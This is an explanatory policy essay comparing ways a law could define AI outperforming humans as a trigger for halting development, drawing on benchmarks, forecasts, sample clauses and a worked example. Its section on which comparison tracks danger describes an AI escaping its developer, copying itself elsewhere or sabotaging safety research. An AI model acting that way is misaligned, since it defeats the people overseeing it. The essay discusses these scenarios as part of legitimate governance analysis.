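The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects in areas such as design, animation, architecture and data analysis. The score is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good as what a human professional delivered. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

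The human opponent is a working professional, who may be far from the best in the field. Someone equally good would score at least 50%. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, so it is still somewhat worse than the typical professional on this mix of projects, and further behind the best. The GDPval result was much higher, probably because GDPval's tasks are shorter and more of them end in a document or spreadsheet.

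Fable 5.2 does much better on the single-person test, using the same index. A versatile freelancer who could take on a quarter of the projects and match the original work on 60% of those would score 15% on the whole index, far below Fable 5.2. The AI is worse than the architect at architecture and the animator at animation, but it would easily outscore either of them across all the projects.

### Writing, persuasion, forecasting and management

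Evidence is scarcer and older in fields where answers can't be checked automatically. Most of the studies below used models that are now well out of date, so their results are better treated as a minimum for AI's current ability.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI with graduates and students of leading creative writing programmes at writing short passages in the style of 50 award-winning authors. Readers with the same training as the human writers strongly preferred the human versions when the AI had only instructions and examples. The preference reversed once the researchers had trained a model further on an author's complete works. The AI therefore beat well-trained writers at imitation over a few hundred words. The study didn't test novels, or compare the AI with the award-winning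 authors themselves, who would be the obvious opponents in a best-specialist test.

Studies of persuasion often compare AI with ordinary people. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues paid online participants a bonus for steering a quiz-taker towards a particular answer. The quiz-takers followed the human persuaders about 60% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 68%. No trial lawyers, diplomats or top salespeople took part. Persuading a stranger about a quiz question in a text chat is also much easier than persuading a client over several months.

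The human benchmark in forecasting is much harder to beat. ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI models with *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. Scores are the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better. In October 2025, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model scored 0.101. The human score uses the median of many superforecasters' predictions for each question, and pooled forecasts are usually better than most individual ones. An AI could therefore beat the best single forecaster before it beat this benchmark. The institute projected at the time that AI would catch up in about November 2026, with a range of more than two years, but that projection doesn't show whether AI has caught up.

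Whether AI is superhuman at strategy depends heavily on what counts as strategy. Specialised programs have beaten the best human players at chess since the 1990s and at Go since 2016. In 2022, Meta's Cicero finished in the top 10% of players who played more than one game of Diplomacy, a board game that requires negotiation. A general model can beat any human at chess if it is allowed to use a chess program. These results are weak evidence of how AI would do at business strategy.

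Management tests sometimes compare AI with a single beginner. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench* (2025) tests how well an AI runs a simulated vending machine business, starting with $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200, though some of its runs went badly wrong after an early mistake. The one person who tried it, without preparation, ended with $844. An experienced shopkeeper might have done far better than both the AI and the beginner. No study has compared a current model with excellent managers at hiring people, settling a dispute between departments or leading a company through a crisis.

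### The results by domain

Including the diagnosis study, the evidence covers 12 areas:

| Domain | Human opponent | Result | Who is beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Everyone who had tried the open problems | Proofs of the local smoothing conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis | Best human, at solving stated problems |
| Theoretical physics | Experts who wrote the solutions | 49 of 50 calculations correct | Best human probably matched, on calculations |
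| Board games | World champions | Specialised programs win at chess and Go | Best human |
| Programming | Skilled professionals | AI usually matches or beats them | Typical specialist |
| Office tasks | Experienced professionals | AI won or tied 70.9% (December 2025) | Typical specialist |
| Literary writing | Writers with graduate training | Readers preferred specially trained AI | Typical specialist, in short passages |
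| Medical diagnosis | General physicians | 83% against 36% with reference material | Typical generalist; specialists untested |
| Persuasion | Paid online participants | About 68% against 60% | Ordinary person; specialists untested |
| Forecasting | Pooled superforecasters | Behind in October 2025 | Neither then; no current result |
| Management | One beginner | AI earned more in a simulation | Beginner only; specialists untested |
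| AI research | Researchers with a successful new method | At most 15% of their gain in the fair test | Not the best; typical researcher uncertain |
| Freelance projects | Working professionals | AI at least as good in 41.3% | Neither |

On the best-specialist test, AI wins in three areas and loses in two. Seven others don't have enough data for a verdict: programming, office tasks, literary writing, diagnosis, persuasion, forecasting and management. In most of the seven, AI has outperformed some people, but nobody has tested a current model against the best people available.

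If these 12 areas were the official list, a 95% quota would require winning all 12, because 11 wins are only 92%. AI has lost two, so it would fail. For "most", it would need seven wins, including at least four of the seven undecided areas, which is possible. Programming and diagnosis look like the best candidates because AI is far ahead of the opponents it has faced there, but beating a typical professional by a wide margin doesn't show that it would beat the best one.

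The list probably also makes AI look better than it is. Researchers mostly build benchmarks for work with checkable answers, where AI is strongest. Teaching a child to read, editing a long book and negotiating a peace agreement are also cognitive work, but they aren't in the table because hardly anyone has measured them properly. A longer list would probably add blank entries rather than AI wins.

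The table also combines several AI systems. GPT-6 Astra did the physics, Claude Fable 5.2 did the freelance projects, Microsoft's system made the diagnoses, and specialised programs played chess and Go. A trigger would normally apply to one system, which would have to achieve all these results itself. This may not matter much for the leading general models, since they tend to be good at similar things. But GPT-6 Astra scored only about 21% on the freelance projects, half of Fable 5.2's score. Treating the best result in each row as the work of one AI therefore describes a system stronger than any in the table, which is the same mistake as treating the human frontier as one person.

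## When each reading would start a halt, and what each error costs

If a law halted AI development once a system had a higher overall score across the professions than any one person, the halt would probably begin the day the law took effect. If the halt applied only once a system beat the best specialist in nearly every profession, it would begin later, perhaps in 2028 and perhaps well into the 2030s. The table uses 20 professions as the domains and lists the main readings from easiest to hardest for an AI with fairly even abilities to meet.

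| Reading | Has AI met it? | Forecast dates |
|---|---|---|
| Higher total score than any one person | Met, very probably | Elon Musk: end of 2026 or 2027 |
| Wins 19 of 20 domains against each person | Disputed, probably unmet | None |
| Beats the best specialist in 11 of 20 domains | Disputed, for lack of evidence | Anthropic: early 2027, for a similar standard |
| Beats the best specialist in 19 of 20 domains | Unmet | AI Futures Project: late 2028 to mid-2033, before its latest update |
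| Beats large groups of experts in 19 of 20 domains | Unmet | Musk: 2030 or 2031, for all people combined |

On a list of basic mental abilities instead of professions, the top row would be disputed too.

### How unevenness changes the order

A jagged AI can meet these readings in a different order. This example uses the bell-curve model again, with a correlation of 0.3 between its 20 fields, and assumes that an AI gains one human standard deviation a year in every field, a rate invented to keep the arithmetic simple. A smooth AI starts at the human average in every field. A jagged AI starts at the same level in 11 fields but four years behind in the other nine.

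| Reading | Smooth AI | Jagged AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | Year 3.7 | Year 5.5 |
| 19 of 20 domains against each person | Year 5.5 | Year 9.3 |
| Best specialist in 11 of 20 | Year 6.3 | Year 6.3 |
| Best specialist in 19 of 20 | Just after year 6.3 | Just after year 10.3 |

The jagged AI beats the best specialists in most fields three years before it can win 19 fields against every individual. Until then, someone is better than it at two of its nine weak fields. If the weak fields trailed by eight years instead of four, they would lower its average so much that it would pass even the total-score form a year after beating the best specialists in most fields.

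A legislator who wants a later halt can't rely on a stronger human benchmark alone, because a best-specialist clause that uses the word "most" may start a halt well before a single-person clause that uses "essentially all".

### Forecasts that name their comparison

Many forecasts don't say whom the AI will outperform. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* that rival AI billionaires expect this even sooner, but they and Altman may have different events in mind.

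At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest, and AI smarter than all of humanity together by 2030 or 2031. In March 2024 he had predicted 2025 and 2029, so both dates have moved back by a year or two while the gap between them has stayed at about four years. "Smarter than any human" best fits the total-score form. Outperforming all of humanity together is harder than outperforming the tens of thousands of experts in the group test. On Musk's dates, two people who read "all humans" in the Statement on Superintelligence differently could expect the ban to start applying about four years apart.

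The AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed forecasts for the best-specialist test. In January 2026, according to its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the median date of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was December 2030. He thought the milestone equally likely to come before or after then. His colleague Eli Lifland's median was January 2035. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that both moved their medians about a year and a half earlier in April, largely because coding had progressed faster than they expected. By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2028, about two years earlier than his January forecast, according to a reader's comment on the project's blog.

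The group changed its mind again on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They mean a system that a company would rather rely on alone than employ a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This threshold compares AI with a group of people in a single field. They were responding to METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. That would put events five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's own scenario of very fast progress. They wrote the post in a hurry and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion.

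Once AI can do all AI research, the remaining readings could follow quickly. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of fully automated coding, and a 60% chance within three years, according to the AI Futures Project. Since an AI would match the top experts at some point between those two milestones, these figures imply at least a 60% chance that it would far surpass the best specialists within three years of matching them. But in some of the project's simulations, the acceleration fades until developers get more computing power.

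All these dates depend on quantities that are hard to measure. In February, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) pointed out that one parameter in the AI Futures model could shift the predicted date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The parameter describes whether the length of tasks AI can complete grows at a steady exponential rate or faster. The evidence of faster progress in November makes the late end of that range look less likely, but it doesn't measure the parameter.

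On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra gave separate probabilities for several AI outcomes in her predictions for the end of 2026. She gave a 10% chance that AI could do nearly all AI research without people. She gave a 5% chance of an AI that achieves ambitious long-term goals in any domain better than the world's leading expert there, in similar time and at similar cost. Her examples were better physics than Einstein's and better statecraft than Kissinger's. She gave a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control.

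Some of Cotra's other predictions can now be checked. Her median for the longest task in METR's measurements was 24 hours, close to the 27 hours METR reported in November. But she was about 80% sure that AI still wouldn't be able to write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science, and this autumn's proofs have contradicted that. She may have underestimated AI in its strongest fields, although nothing public suggests that the 5% event will happen in the last few weeks of the year.

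The closest forecast for AI that is better than the best specialist in "most" fields is Anthropic's. The company expected "powerful AI", which it defines as AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made the prediction more precise and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

### If the halt starts too early

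If the total-score reading became law this month, nearly every leading general model would be over the threshold, including those that programmers, doctors and small firms rely on every day. If the law banned possession as well as development, these people would lose those models. If it banned only development, they could keep them but would not get better ones, and a hospital would have to wait longer for a system that could match its best cardiologist.

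An early halt could also turn supporters against the rule. People who favour a ban on superintelligence may feel deceived when they learn that it covers the software that does their accounts. Opponents of the Sanders–Casar bill already use its effect on current models as their main argument. If a government suspended the ban under that pressure, it might struggle to pass a better one later.

A trigger that every leading model has already met also gives regulators no warning. From 2002 to 2011, the United States had a terrorism alert with five colours, and it never went below yellow, the middle one. People learned to ignore it. For a numerical version, suppose that one new AI model in 20 has a dangerous new ability. If all 20 meet the trigger, a regulator who learns that a model has met it still thinks the chance of danger is one in 20. If 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless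 ones meet a different trigger, the chance rises to

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%.

That is high enough to justify an expensive investigation.

The best argument for an early trigger is that a government can lift a mistaken halt, but a loss of control may be irreversible. Stopping early might also give up less than it seems. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a given AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years, so people would keep getting more out of models that had stopped improving. But most of the fall comes from better algorithms. If a halt also stopped efficiency research, leaving only hardware gains of about 1.5 times a year, the same job would still cost about $39 million in eight years.

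Someone who wants to stop AI at roughly today's level doesn't need to compare it with people. A law could instead set a date or limit computing power. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more open and spreading power across more companies and countries.

### If the halt starts too late

With a quota of 19 domains out of 20, two weak domains are enough to prevent a halt indefinitely. Cotra thought AI would probably still be unable to organise an ordinary wedding for 100 guests or make a short film good enough for a festival by the end of 2026. Under this quota, a developer could carry on with an AI that surpassed every hacker, virologist and AI researcher in the world but was still worse than a good wedding planner and a good film director.

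Suppose that at some future date an AI has a 90% chance of beating the best specialist in each of 20 fields, and that the results are independent across fields. The chance that it beats the best specialist in at least 19 fields is 39%. A quota of 100% would require all 20, and the chance of a halt would then be 12%. The chance that it beats every expert in cyberattack, biology and AI research is 73%. Real fields are not independent, because one improvement in a model often helps in many of them, and this would bring the 39% and 73% figures closer together.

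The dangerous fields may also be among the first in which AI surpasses people. AI improves fastest where a computer can check the work, as it can in hacking, where a break-in either succeeds or fails. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would have even odds of completing some easily checked software tasks that would take a person years or decades, provided the tasks needed few new ideas. Biology is slower to check because cells take time to grow. But nothing suggests that AI has to improve in the slowest fields, which might include wedding planning, before it becomes dangerous.

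If a halt starts only when an AI beats the best specialist in every field, a developer would have a reason to leave its model weak in two harmless fields, because improving it there would bring the halt closer. An evaluator could hardly prove that the neglect was deliberate, since every company has to choose what to work on.

Testing adds further delay, since finding the best people in 20 fields, running the tests and waiting 60 days for challengers could easily take half a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until security and alignment are much better. Mowshowitz adds that many people remain sceptical of such short timelines. But if Christiano is right, evaluators might still be recruiting experts when the danger arrives.

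Defenders of a strict test can reply that it doesn't have to cover every danger. A law can set separate limits for hacking, weapons and automated AI research, as the Sanders–Casar bill tries to do, and reserve the ban on superintelligence for systems that almost everyone would recognise as superhuman. A narrow ban may also last longer, because fewer people would have a reason to repeal it. This reply holds if the separate limits pass and work. If Congress passed only the ban, it wouldn't apply until AI met the test in the fields where it lags.

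### Which comparison tracks the danger

To take over a country, an AI would have to defeat or get around its institutions, which are much stronger than any individual. The best physicist, lawyer or general in the world couldn't overthrow a government alone. Cotra's definition of unrecoverable loss of control reflects this by requiring that the AI systems operate without any human or organisation in charge, and that they could withstand even a highly coordinated attempt by the US military to destroy them or bring them back under control. She thought this ten times less likely by the end of 2026 than an AI that dominates the top experts, partly because there would be little time left for loss of control after such an AI arrived. This argument favours the group test, or a test of power like the one in the British bill.

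But an AI may not need to face the army. It would first have to escape the company that built it, where only a few dozen people might be watching it, relying heavily on other AI systems. An AI that could outwit these people might copy itself elsewhere or sabotage the company's safety research long before it could withstand a military attack. People might also hand over power willingly, for example by letting AI run a ministry because it is cheaper. The group test would give no warning in any of these cases.

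Copying is a reason to set the trigger even lower. A company that trains one broad AI can run thousands of copies of it, each with the same memories. Genewein and colleagues note that copies can share what they learn almost instantly, and that a developer can train one copy as a specialist and then reproduce it as often as needed. A human organisation would have to hire and train each specialist separately. If the computing power available to AI, adjusted for better algorithms, keeps growing tenfold a year, in ten years developers could run ten billion copies for every one they can run today, which is more than the world's population. Twenty thousand copies of an AI that is only as good as a typical specialist could do as much work as a large corporation, even though the best specialist in each field would still outperform the AI.

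Twenty thousand copies don't have 20,000 independent opinions, however. When nine doctors pool their diagnoses, they do well partly because they make different mistakes, while copies of one model tend to make the same ones. If each member of a group makes errors of typical size *σ*, and any two members' errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the error in the average of *n* members' answers is

*σ* √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / *n*).

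Averaging the estimates of nine people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 reduces the error by 46%, while averaging those of 20,000 AI copies with a correlation of 0.8 reduces it by only 11%. Both correlations are invented. Adding copies also helps little when a problem needs one insight that no copy can reach.

How much copies help thus depends on the work. They add little to a single hard judgement, but they can divide up a search through millions of lines of code for security flaws, where one success may be enough. So the case for an early trigger is stronger for cyberattack than for statecraft. A law could account for copies without lowering the threshold for everything, by letting evaluators run as many as the developer could and compare the whole group with the human opponent.

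Both arguments treat the domains as equal, but some are more dangerous than others. Cotra's main route to catastrophe begins with the automation of AI research, which leads to rapid improvement everywhere else. If this is right, beating humans at AI research matters far more than beating them in most of the other domains combined, and the most informative test is probably the one Lifland and colleagues use, which compares AI with a team of the best human researchers. A halt triggered by that test could prove unnecessary if a lack of computing power stopped the acceleration, but waiting to find out would mean letting the process begin.

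### Three sample clauses

All three clauses below use the same 20 domains and the same scale. A clause based on the single-person test could read:

> Development of an AI system must stop if its average score is at least five points higher than that of every person the National Testing Institute examines. The Institute must seek out the strongest all-rounders. They may use any tools except AI, and the system may use any software and any number of copies that its developer could provide.

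For the best-specialist test, the opponent changes and the clause needs a quota:

> Development must stop if the system beats the leading specialist in at least 19 of the 20 domains, by at least five points in each. Both sides may use the tools listed above. The Institute chooses three specialists in each domain, and anyone else may challenge the result within 60 days.

For the group test, the clause needs a team small enough to recruit:

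> Development must stop if, in at least 19 of the 20 domains, the system beats an organised team of 200 leading experts by at least five points. Each team has 60 days. Both sides may use the tools listed above. An international panel recruits the teams and marks all the work without knowing who produced it.

Now suppose that evaluators test an invented system, Model K, with these results:

| Domains | Model K | Best all-rounder | Best specialist | Expert team |
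|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, virology and AI research | 110 | 60 | 90 | 100 |
| 11 others, including law and accounting | 97 | 60 | 90 | 100 |
| Four others, including novel writing | 85 | 60 | 90 | 100 |
| Management and teaching young children | 50 | 60 | 90 | 100 |

Model K averages about 92 against the all-rounder's 60, so its development stops under the single-person clause. It doesn't stop under either of the other clauses, because the model beats the best specialist by five points in only 14 domains and the expert team in only three.

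Changing only the way the clauses count wins reverses all three results:

| Clause | As drafted | Changed to | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-person | Halt | 19 of 20 domains against each person | No halt, since the all-rounder wins two |
| Best-specialist | No halt | 11 of 20 domains | Halt |
| Group | No halt | Any one of cyberattack, virology and AI research | Halt |

The changed group clause requires Model K's developer to stop improving it because it beats 200 leading experts at cyberattack. Model K still loses to a specialist in six domains, including novel writing and management, and under the original best-specialist clause the developer could keep improving it until it wins five of them.
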